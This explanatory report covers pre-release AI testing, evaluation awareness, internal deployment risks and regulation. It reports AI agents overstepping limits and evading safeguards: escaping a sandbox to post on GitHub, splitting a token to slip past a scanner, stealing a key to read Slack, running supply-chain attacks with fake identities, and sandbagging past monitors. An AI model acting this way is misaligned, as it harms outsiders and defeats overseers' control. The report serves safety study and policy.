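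## How well does a test before release predict behaviour after it?

A test before release can predict a common failure fairly well if people later use the model much as the testers did. It gives much weaker evidence about rare failures, and it can't prove that a model lacks an ability. Anthropic found its three break-ins among 141,006 past runs. At that rate, a tester who ran 500 trials would have had about a 99% chance of seeing none.

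### What a clean test leaves open

If a model fails at a true rate p, the chance that testers see no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test, which is the highest rate that would still produce a clean test one time in 20. For a large test, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

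After 10,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model a billion times, anywhere from zero to 300,000 failures would be consistent with the test. Testers would need a billion clean trials to lower the bound to 3 failures in a billion uses.

The bound assumes that the trials are independent. If testers ask 100 questions 100 times each, they have 10,000 answers, but a model that handles a question safely once will often do so again. In the worst case, the repeats add no information and the bound is about 3 in 100, or 30 million failures in a billion uses. Agents can also influence one another. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face through a shared message board, and testing each agent alone would not have revealed that risk.

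The trials must also resemble real use. Attackers search for requests that make a model fail, so their requests cause failures far more often than a random sample would. Even a new image format made a good kidney model useless in Toronto's silent trial. Failure rates also depend on the model's set-up. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it gives customers, attacks outside the task became more than 100 times rarer.

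Testers also have to notice the failures. If their scoring software catches only half of them, finding no failures in n trials is still consistent with a true failure rate of about 6/n.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers can learn more from each question by estimating how close the model came to failing. A model's answers vary, so one that refuses a question on the first try may give a harmful answer on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this variation to forecast failures too rare to appear in a small test.

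The researchers first estimate the probability that each test question will produce a harmful answer, either by asking the question many times or by reading the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They then take the ten riskiest questions, work out how quickly the risk rises towards the top of the ranking, and extend that trend to the larger number of questions expected after release.

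To make the trend easier to extend, they convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually high and low values, suggests that the highest scores will often lie close to a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here one question in n has a score of at least ψ, and the researchers estimate a and b from the test. Each tenfold increase in n shrinks −ln p by the same proportion.

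Suppose one test question in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. If p is that chance, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, it reaches about 3.1 for one question in 10,000 and 2.0 for one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 4.6% and 13%. The worst of 100,000 questions would therefore produce a harmful answer on roughly 13% of tries, compared with 1% for the worst of the 1,000 test questions.

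Jones and colleagues tried the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A Claude model trained to comply with any request wrote 100,000 questions about each. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and earlier versions of both that had not had safety training.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors came to less than two percentage points. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the questions. Underestimates are more dangerous because they can lead a developer to release a model that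 needs more work.

The method was more accurate at forecasting how many questions would cross a chosen level of risk, where it was typically off by a factor of six or seven. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled complete answers and checked them for a telltale word. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst question would elicit that word more than half the time.

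Jones and colleagues extended trends by at most a factor of 1,000, but forecasting from 1,000 test questions to a billion uses requires a factor of a million. They also forecast behaviour only on questions from the same source as the test questions. The method therefore accounts for the size of a test, but not for whether its questions resemble what people will ask.

### Replaying past conversations

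OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic by building them from its users' past conversations. Its researchers called an early version "production evaluations" in 2025. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a fuller version and compare its forecasts with what happened after release.

The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. The researchers use the share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour to forecast how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released,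 they run the same checks on real conversations with it.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The table shows four results for GPT-5.4, in faulty replies per 100,000.

| Kind of content | Observed with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
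| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Across 60 comparisons from three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate, and the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a forecast of no change from the previous model would also correlate well with the results, because some faults are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the no-change forecast in only 11 of 20 categories and was no better overall.

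The simulation was more useful when behaviour did change. Among the 11 faults whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it beat the no-change forecast for 8. It also predicted the direction of large changes correctly in 12 of the 13 cases where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's usual tests, which were right in 7. Those tests use conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. A developer can't know in advance which faults will change, but it can treat a large forecast change as a reason to investigate.

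The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

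The team registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts on 20 April 2026, after the model's release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results, which protected the forecasts from hindsight. The team had registered an earlier set on 6 March, before the launch, and then improved its method. That first set also did no better overall than the no-change forecast.

Even a large sample can miss a rare, serious fault. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Noticing a new kind of fault is even harder, because one odd reply may not stand out. When the researchers looked for unknown faults in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies, they assumed their search would find any fault that appeared at least ten times. They found no new faults, which on their assumptions ruled out any more common than about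 29 in a million replies. A fault just below that rate could still appear about 29,000 times in a billion replies.

Outside testers rarely have access to a developer's private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, but the predictions were still accurate enough to separate common faults from rare ones.

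### Simulating an agent's work

An agent's next step depends on files, programs and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased agent use the live versions could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another AI model to simulate the tools. This simulator has access to the original record, a copy of the code from that time, and examples of real tool responses.

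To check how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed a judging model one real and one simulated piece of work and asked which was real. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated one half the time. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases with a basic simulator and 49.5% with the full one. In the later simulation of GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 42.6%.

For that simulation, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Monitoring software flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. In one flagged case, an employee had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

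A rate of 34 in 54,218 would mean about 630 such actions in a million similar tasks. Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. By the 3/n rule, finding no such flags in this many tasks is still consistent with a rate of up to about 55 in a million. OpenAI presents the simulation mainly as evidence about use by its own staff, because customers will give Astra different work.

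### Why a test can miss an ability

A random sample of ordinary use won't show the most a model could do, so people testing for dangerous abilities give it hard tasks. The model may still fail because it lacks time, tools or clear instructions.

A test can also miss an ability if it allows too few attempts. An agent that solves a task on 10% of independent attempts has a 59% chance of failing all five attempts in a test, but a criminal who uses it 50 times has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once. Limits on computing power can hide abilities too, and AISI has found that raising these limits changes how fast AI appears to be progressing.

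AISI's hardest hacking exercise shows how much a time limit can understate a model's ability. AISI spent five months building the exercise, Zero Energy, which imitates a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished.

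GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A tester who stopped every run after a day would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but AISI says better supporting software, larger budgets or human guidance could improve results. Sol's failures are therefore weak evidence about what it could do with skilled help.

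The successes establish a minimum level of ability under the test's conditions, some of which made the attack easier. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. A real company with an alert security team might have stopped them. The result therefore raises the estimate of the models' abilities, but it doesn't show how likely they would be to break into any particular company.

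A model could also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When testers instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, it could evade monitors designed to detect it. This makes an unexpectedly low score harder to trust, although it doesn't show that Astra sandbags without instructions.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can distort results in either direction. A model might behave better because it expects someone to check its work, or take more risks because it believes nothing in the test is real.

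Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model a complete record and asked whether it came from a test. They had a monitor search the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

| Source of the records | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
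|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulation from past conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

When asked, the model could identify nearly every conventional test, even if it hadn't mentioned being tested while doing the task. Monitoring a model's written reasoning can therefore greatly underestimate its ability to recognise tests. The copy of GPT-5.2 relied mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions, which explains why replayed conversations look much more natural. It misjudged some real conversations in which students asked for help with school assignments.

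An agent can find more clues by exploring its surroundings. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite AISI's initial precautions.

Models can also become more aware during training that they are being tested. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) announced tests developed with Apollo Research for scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. In one experimental OpenAI training run reported in September 2025, the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

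The reasoning of newer models has mentioned being tested more often, although figures from different tests aren't directly comparable. In Apollo's tests before the release of GPT-6 Astra, this happened in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, it happened in 50.6% of samples.

Astra behaved well in much of Apollo's testing. In one simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because it so often recognised the tests.

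### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural tests of alignment. They cite work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3. The size of the effect is harder to measure, because a model may mention the test and then do what it would have done anyway.

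OpenAI looks for what it calls "oversight gaming", where a model seems to act on its reasoning about oversight in a way that undermines the result. A monitor judges this by reading the model's reasoning, so it can't prove what caused the behaviour. The reasoning may also leave out the real cause, and Astra tends to write less reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the simulation of OpenAI's coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI repeated its comparison using only the tasks on which neither model had shown awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all the tasks. Written awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage in that simulation. Unwritten awareness still could, and this possibility is worth taking seriously because GPT-5.2 was able to identify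 tests it had never mentioned.

### AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

Before Astra's release, AISI tested whether the model would attack outsiders, as agents had in earlier incidents. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in which previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet's responses. AISI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

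GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and added malicious code to simulated open-source projects.

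Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. Asking permission is a useful safeguard only if the agent waits for someone authorised to give it.

How often Astra attacked depended heavily on details of the instructions that a real user might not think about. In the counts that AISI supplied for OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they excluded it more explicitly. The 12% differs from the 29.2% that AISI published more than three weeks later, possibly because the two figures come from different versions of the test.

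The 29.2% is therefore the attack rate under the test's conditions, not across all of Astra's work. Forecasting attacks after release also requires knowing how often users put it in a similar position and how often its safeguards fail. If both happen together in one task in 10,000, a million tasks would include 100 dangerous ones and about 29 attacks. If they happen together in one task in a million, there would be about one attack in every 3.4 million tasks. AISI's test can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

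One rough comparison with the real internet comes from July, when AISI recorded unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 runs (2.9%), compared with 6.3% in the simulation. The similarity between these rates means little, because one case in 35 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 0.1% to about 15%, and the July exercise used different tasks and counted other actions besides completed supply-chain attacks.

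The models' ranking may not hold in other situations either, since Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test with a planted secret string.

Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that no real people were involved, the result would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. But a model can be wrong about this, as Mythos 5 was in July. AISI concluded that Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

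AISI knew which behaviour to look for because other agents had already shown it. It considers past incidents a valuable source of tests, but says that finding failures no earlier model has shown is an "urgent and open technical question".

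## What risks come from using a model inside the company before release?

Developers run many of their tests to decide whether to release a model. By the time they run these tests, their staff may have relied on the model for weeks or months, often with fewer restrictions and wider access than customers will get. During that time, someone could steal or misuse the model, and the model could damage company systems or pass its faults on to a successor.

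### At work before the announcement

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview was available to Anthropic's staff from 24 February 2026, at least six weeks before its announcement. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the model was "widely used internally" late in its development. It also cites the company's own estimate that the model made staff four times as productive on average, but someone who finishes tasks four times as fast doesn't necessarily make discoveries four times as fast.

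Pistillo (2026) writes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also seem to have been used inside their companies before release. He cites METR's review of four developers in early 2026, which found that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

Charnock and colleagues focus on "privileged tasks", work that shapes the developer's own research and systems, such as running AI experiments, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining the computers they run on. The definition includes work done by models that customers can already buy, because an agent that edits training code poses much the same danger whether or not outsiders can use it. OpenAI's researchers, for instance, used the company's coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for new Codex releases.

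Some staff can use versions of a model that never refuse a request, rewrite its standing instructions, or let one AI system direct others. Delaney and colleagues expect the gap between internal and public models to widen, because a company whose model greatly speeds up AI research may not want to sell it to competitors. Such a model might never go through the tests for release.

### Four routes to harm

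An employee with access to a model's weights, or an AI agent working on the company's systems, could steal the model by copying its weights to a computer outside the company. Whoever received the copy could train away its refusals and use it without monitoring. Delaney and colleagues think outside hackers would find an internal model no easier to steal than a released one, so they concentrate on insiders, including any who work for a foreign government. They quote Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more security than it had achieved. Tests at release can estimate how much harm a stolen copy could do, but the thief may already have had it for weeks.

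An employee can also misuse a model without stealing it. Someone with access to a version that never refuses could ask it to plan a cyberattack or help design a weapon, and the only safeguards would be the company's access rules and monitoring. Testing how well the public version refuses such requests does not measure this risk.

A model used inside the company can do harm that nobody asked for. An agent that meets an obstacle in its assigned work may use its permissions or a flaw in the system to get past it without approval. It might delete data, read private messages or start further agents. METR's review, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), found that the agents developers used internally could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working without any person knowing, and that they plausibly had a reason to try. Tests at release may reveal a model's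 tendency to act without approval, but they can't undo any harm it has already done inside the company.

Faults can also pass from one model to the next. Suppose a model that tends to cheat on tests grades the practice answers of its successor. If it gives high marks to answers that cheat, training will reinforce cheating in the successor, and the developers will see only rising scores. A model or an employee could also cause the same damage deliberately by corrupting the training data or code. Testers may catch the fault when they examine the successor, unless the older model also helped write the tests or the monitoring software.

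An ordinary training mistake can affect several models. Delaney and colleagues report at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models based on their written reasoning, affecting Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such training can teach a model to hide thoughts that monitors need to see. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much its mistake had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

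### OpenAI's pause of internal use

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) identifies it as the model that had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture, a result the company had announced about two months earlier. OpenAI had limited and monitored the model's use, but its earlier tests had missed the failures that followed.

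One failure occurred when an OpenAI model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its entry.

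OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and started using it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The leak exposed little more than a clever training technique. But an agent that can post a contest entry through a hole in its sandbox could send out passwords or private code the same way.

In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers. A scanner detected an authentication token, which works like a password, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when its program ran, so the scanner never read the whole token. It told the user what it was doing and why. Software that checks one action at a time can miss this kind of workaround because each step may look acceptable.

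OpenAI stopped internal access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that follows each session from start to finish. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Because the user wants the task finished, this works best when they have time to read what the agent has done.

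OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than the old ones, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model logged into other running machines under its user's account and tried to enter machines belonging to other employees, without a good reason. A security team might rate that as more severe, because many break-ins spread from machine to machine.

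OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before its July disclosure and said it had seen no serious circumvention since. The day it published this, it was learning that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. Those agents were taking a test rather than doing internal work, so OpenAI's statement may still have been true. But OpenAI had missed that attack for more than a week, so its report of no serious circumvention is less reassuring.

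In August, OpenAI acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when nobody needs them, and extended monitoring beyond high-risk internal uses.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act refer directly to internal use. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The EU AI Act refers to internal use less directly, but its code of practice contains several duties that could apply to companies that sign it.

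| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes | Yes, for models with a link to New York | Disputed |
| Plans | A published account of how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use | Nearly the same | A safety framework covering the model's whole life |
| Regular reports | Confidential summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same | Updated reports when a model's risks change materially |
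| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

Both state laws require the plan to address the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, so a developer can comply by writing a weak plan and following it. The European code is more specific. Signatories must protect against insiders, including models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems or commit sabotage. They must also assess whether a model could automate AI research, and describe how they use the model to develop, oversee or test other models.

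### Is internal use "putting into service"?

The EU AI Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the European Union, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo argues that a developer does this when it makes a system available to its staff there, even if no customer sees it. The company can be American, as long as the use is in Europe. The Act may also apply if staff in California use the system and their colleagues in Europe use its output.

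The argument is more complicated for general-purpose models, because the Act's duties for them begin when a company places a model "on the market". Although a model that never leaves the company doesn't seem to meet that description, Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Most serious internal use would qualify, since a model needs tools and permissions to act as an agent. Kwon and Casper read the recital the same way.

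A developer could respond by citing another sentence of Recital 97, which exempts a company's own model when it is used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect anyone's rights. An assistant that summarises staff meetings would probably qualify. The exemption is harder to claim for an agent that writes training code for the next commercial model, although the company could argue that the agent isn't essential because its engineers would have managed without it.

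The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow, because the Act treats research aimed at products separately. He borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which associates scientific research with small quantities and controlled conditions. A model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it in isolation might qualify, but a general-purpose model that also improves the company's products would not. Pistillo admits that size is an imperfect guide, since some scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous.

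A further exemption covers research, testing and development before a system goes into service. Pistillo reads it as protecting the work before internal use and ending when that use begins. His case is persuasive for agents that help build commercial models, but he considers the question open.

### What regulators cannot see

Even where a law clearly covers internal use, officials may not know what to ask about. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs to know about a system's abilities and uses to show that a law applies, but may be unable to demand that information until the law applies. Customers and independent researchers, who can reveal problems with a released model, don't see an internal one.

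New York's law partly addresses this by making large developers register, though registration doesn't reveal which models they use. California has no register, but it protects employees who work on these risks and report dangers. Kwon and Casper say New York's law lacks this protection. Both states receive summaries of risk assessments without the underlying test data, and neither law provides a way to check the summaries.

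The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would let officials request a model's code, training data and weights. But its ban on deployment would apply only when a company released the model, so a developer that kept its best model in-house could ignore the bill's duty to cooperate without breaching the ban.

Quarterly summaries can also come too late. If staff use a model for only six weeks before its announcement, that whole period could fall between two reports.

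### The proposed internal-use risk report

Delaney and colleagues propose a single report that would satisfy both the American laws and the European code. In it, the developer would make a safety case for using its riskiest internal model. The developer would have to examine the means, motive and opportunity that the model and insiders each have to cause harm.

| | Harm by the model | Harm by insiders |
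|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores in AI research and hacking, and ability to hide its reasoning | How much the model would help with a weapon or cyberattack, compared with public models |
| Motive | Behaviour when it seems to be unobserved, and past misbehaviour at work | Background checks and breaches of security rules |
| Opportunity | Its permissions, the share of its code that goes into use without human review, and the monitors' success and false alarm rates | How many people can use each version, and who can copy the weights |

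An argument that a model lacks the means to do harm will weaken as models improve. An argument that it lacks the opportunity depends on people regularly testing the controls by trying to break them, since a control can look sound in design but fail in use. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, but motive is hard to measure because a model may only pretend to be aligned. If METR was right about the agents it studied, developers in early 2026 had to rely heavily on limiting opportunity. OpenAI's long-running model found ways around such limits.

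The developer would only have to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI. This keeps the report focused on what is different about the internal model. It also means the acceptable level of risk could rise whenever any company releases a more dangerous model.

A major change that undermined the previous safety case would require a full update within 14 days. If that period had started when Mythos Preview became available to staff, Anthropic's report would have been due by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. A change that undermined only part of the safety case would require a shorter update, also within 14 days, and changes that left it intact could wait for the quarterly report. The developer would also have to present the best arguments against its own conclusion and explain any evidence it left out. It would send the regulator details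 of its defences against insiders in a confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could use them as a guide.

Charnock and colleagues suggest further disclosures that would help outsiders judge how far AI has taken over a company's research. These include how long agents work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how much of the computing power used to run models goes to internal ones.

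### Objections and replies

Developers have good reason to worry that disclosures about internal models will reveal commercial secrets. Competitors could infer from a report of a new model that a large training run has finished, and news that a company has moved computing power to internal research could push rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders first and publishing only summaries, sometimes after a delay. Kwon and Casper note that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already handle commercial secrets. An AI regulator would need similarly secure facilities and expert staff, and would become another target for thieves.

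Reports also cost money to produce. Some of the tests Charnock and colleagues recommend, such as RE-Bench for AI research and SWE-Bench Pro for software engineering, need a lot of computing power and are difficult to run reliably. They propose running them after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, and point out that developers already run them for releases. They acknowledge that the best models may be nearing the maximum scores on these tests, in which case another score would reveal little. Delaney and colleagues would let developers reuse recent results and write shorter reports when little has changed.

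A review before internal use could slow research, especially when engineers change a model every day. Kwon and Casper accept that badly drawn rules could burden harmless experiments. They suggest basing duties on what a system does, such as handling sensitive infrastructure or doing work the company relies on, rather than on whether the company calls it research. They also argue that developers could extend the protections they already build for released models to internal ones. That is easier for a nearly finished model than for an early version that exists for two days. Delaney and colleagues would exempt minor changes, such as adding one tool, and use the quarterly report to catch small changes that add up.

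Some companies may fear embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues concede that no form of confidentiality can stop a regulator from being alarmed by what it reads. They argue that a developer is still better off finding a dangerous practice before it causes an accident, but a company under pressure to launch may prefer not to have the problem in writing. Somebody independent also has to check the report, because the developer writes it. Embedded evaluators could do this if the company let them see the same systems and records.

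## Does separating testing from operation work when the system is itself the hazard?

Separating testing from operation protects people from an agent only while something contains the agent's actions. A storm-warning trial needs no such containment because a warning tool satisfies conditions that an agent does not.

### What makes a closed storm-warning trial safe

A closed trial at the Hazardous Weather Testbed rests on four assumptions. The tornado exists whether or not anyone runs the new tool. A wrong warning hurts people only if somebody acts on it. The tool behaves the same way in a trial as in a forecast office. If the tool turns out to be bad, the Weather Service can stop using it and go back to what it had before.

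| Assumption | Fixed predictor, such as the Toronto kidney model | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard exists without the system | True, because the patient is already ill | Partly true, because criminals exist already but may learn something new | False, because the agent can start an attack that nobody had planned |
| Harm comes only from people acting on the output | True | Mostly true | False, because other software carries out the agent's commands |
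| The system doesn't respond to being tested | True | Doubtful, because some models recognise tests | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| The developer can withdraw a failed system | True, unless people have come to depend on it | True only while the weights stay private | The developer can stop the agent but may be unable to undo what it did |

For a fixed predictor, the exceptions come from the people who work with it. Forecasters may be bolder in an exercise than on duty, and American hospitals could not hide sepsis alerts that their staff already relied on.

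A chatbot's instructions for making a poison harm nobody until someone follows them. If only a tester reads them and keeps them secret, separation works much as it does in tests of tornado warnings, but it stops working if somebody steals the model.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, the main problem is that the results become less reliable. A chatbot that behaves well because it expects to be graded puts nobody at risk during the test, although its good behaviour may mislead the developer into releasing it. Testing an agent that can act on the world by itself can injure someone directly. Both problems arise when an agent wrongly concludes that its targets are simulated, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked a real software project in AISI's test.

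Stopping an agent does not always end the harm. OpenAI's long-running model posted a contest entry through a hole in its sandbox. OpenAI closed the entry, but other contestants had already copied the method. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that training is harder to reverse than internal use or release. A company can end the risk of misuse by customers by ending public access, but a trained model's weights remain worth stealing even if nobody is using them.

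### When is a dangerous test worth running?

One simple rule is to run a test if the harm it is expected to prevent in operation exceeds the harm expected from the test itself. Each side is a product of quantities that testers can at least try to estimate:

harm prevented = chance that the model has the fault × chance that the test finds it × share of the harm avoided by finding it × harm the fault would cause in operation

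harm from the test = number of runs × chance per run that the agent affects outsiders × average harm when it does

Testing a storm-warning tool poses almost no danger, so almost any informative trial is justified. Trials of an agent are harder to judge because the conditions that make a test more revealing also make it more dangerous.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a fault that would do $1 billion of damage after release, and that finding it beforehand would avoid 80% of the damage. An offline test has a 50% chance of finding the fault, and one with open internet access has a 70% chance. Each test consists of 100 runs. An agent affects outsiders in 0.01% of offline runs and 8% of open ones, at an average cost of $5 million. These numbers are illustrative, although 8% is close to the share of AISI's July runs in which an agent acted on outside targets. The last row adds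 a live monitor that stops nine out of ten such actions in time.

| Test (illustrative figures) | Expected harm prevented | Expected harm from the test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | $40 million | $0.05 million | About $40 million |
| Open internet, no live monitor | $56 million | $40 million | $16 million |
| Open internet, with a live monitor | $56 million | $4 million | $52 million |

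All three tests pass the rule, but the unmonitored open test is a bad choice. It prevents $16 million more harm than the offline version but causes about $40 million more. Testers should therefore apply the rule to each added danger, such as internet access or weakened safeguards, as well as to the test as a whole.

With live monitoring, open internet access becomes the best option in this example, but an agent that can evade the monitor would push the expected harm back towards $40 million. If the average harm per incident were below about $2 million, open access would be worth adding even without a monitor. AISI found no lasting harm from its ten runs, while OpenAI's agents stole passwords and private data, so the evidence from 2026 does not settle which figure for average harm is realistic.

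If no test result would change what the developer does, the test prevents no harm and so cannot justify any risk.

Very rare disasters can dominate the calculation. A one-in-a-million chance per run of a $1 trillion disaster would add $100 million to the expected harm from 100 runs, more than any of the three tests prevents. But a model capable of causing such a disaster in a test could also cause one in operation, where it would run far more often. Both sides of the comparison then depend on guesses about events nobody has seen.

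The rule also adds together harm to different people. Future users and the developer gain from the test, while strangers who never agreed to it may be harmed by its accidents. A favourable total does not by itself justify exposing them to that risk, and medical researchers do not accept it as a justification in their own field.

### How other fields test dangerous things

Aviation, medicine, biology and nuclear power have all had to test things that can hurt people during the test. The table shows how each field usually handles this in the United States.

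| Field | Permission before the test | How exposure grows | Where the likeness to AI ends |
|---|---|---|---|
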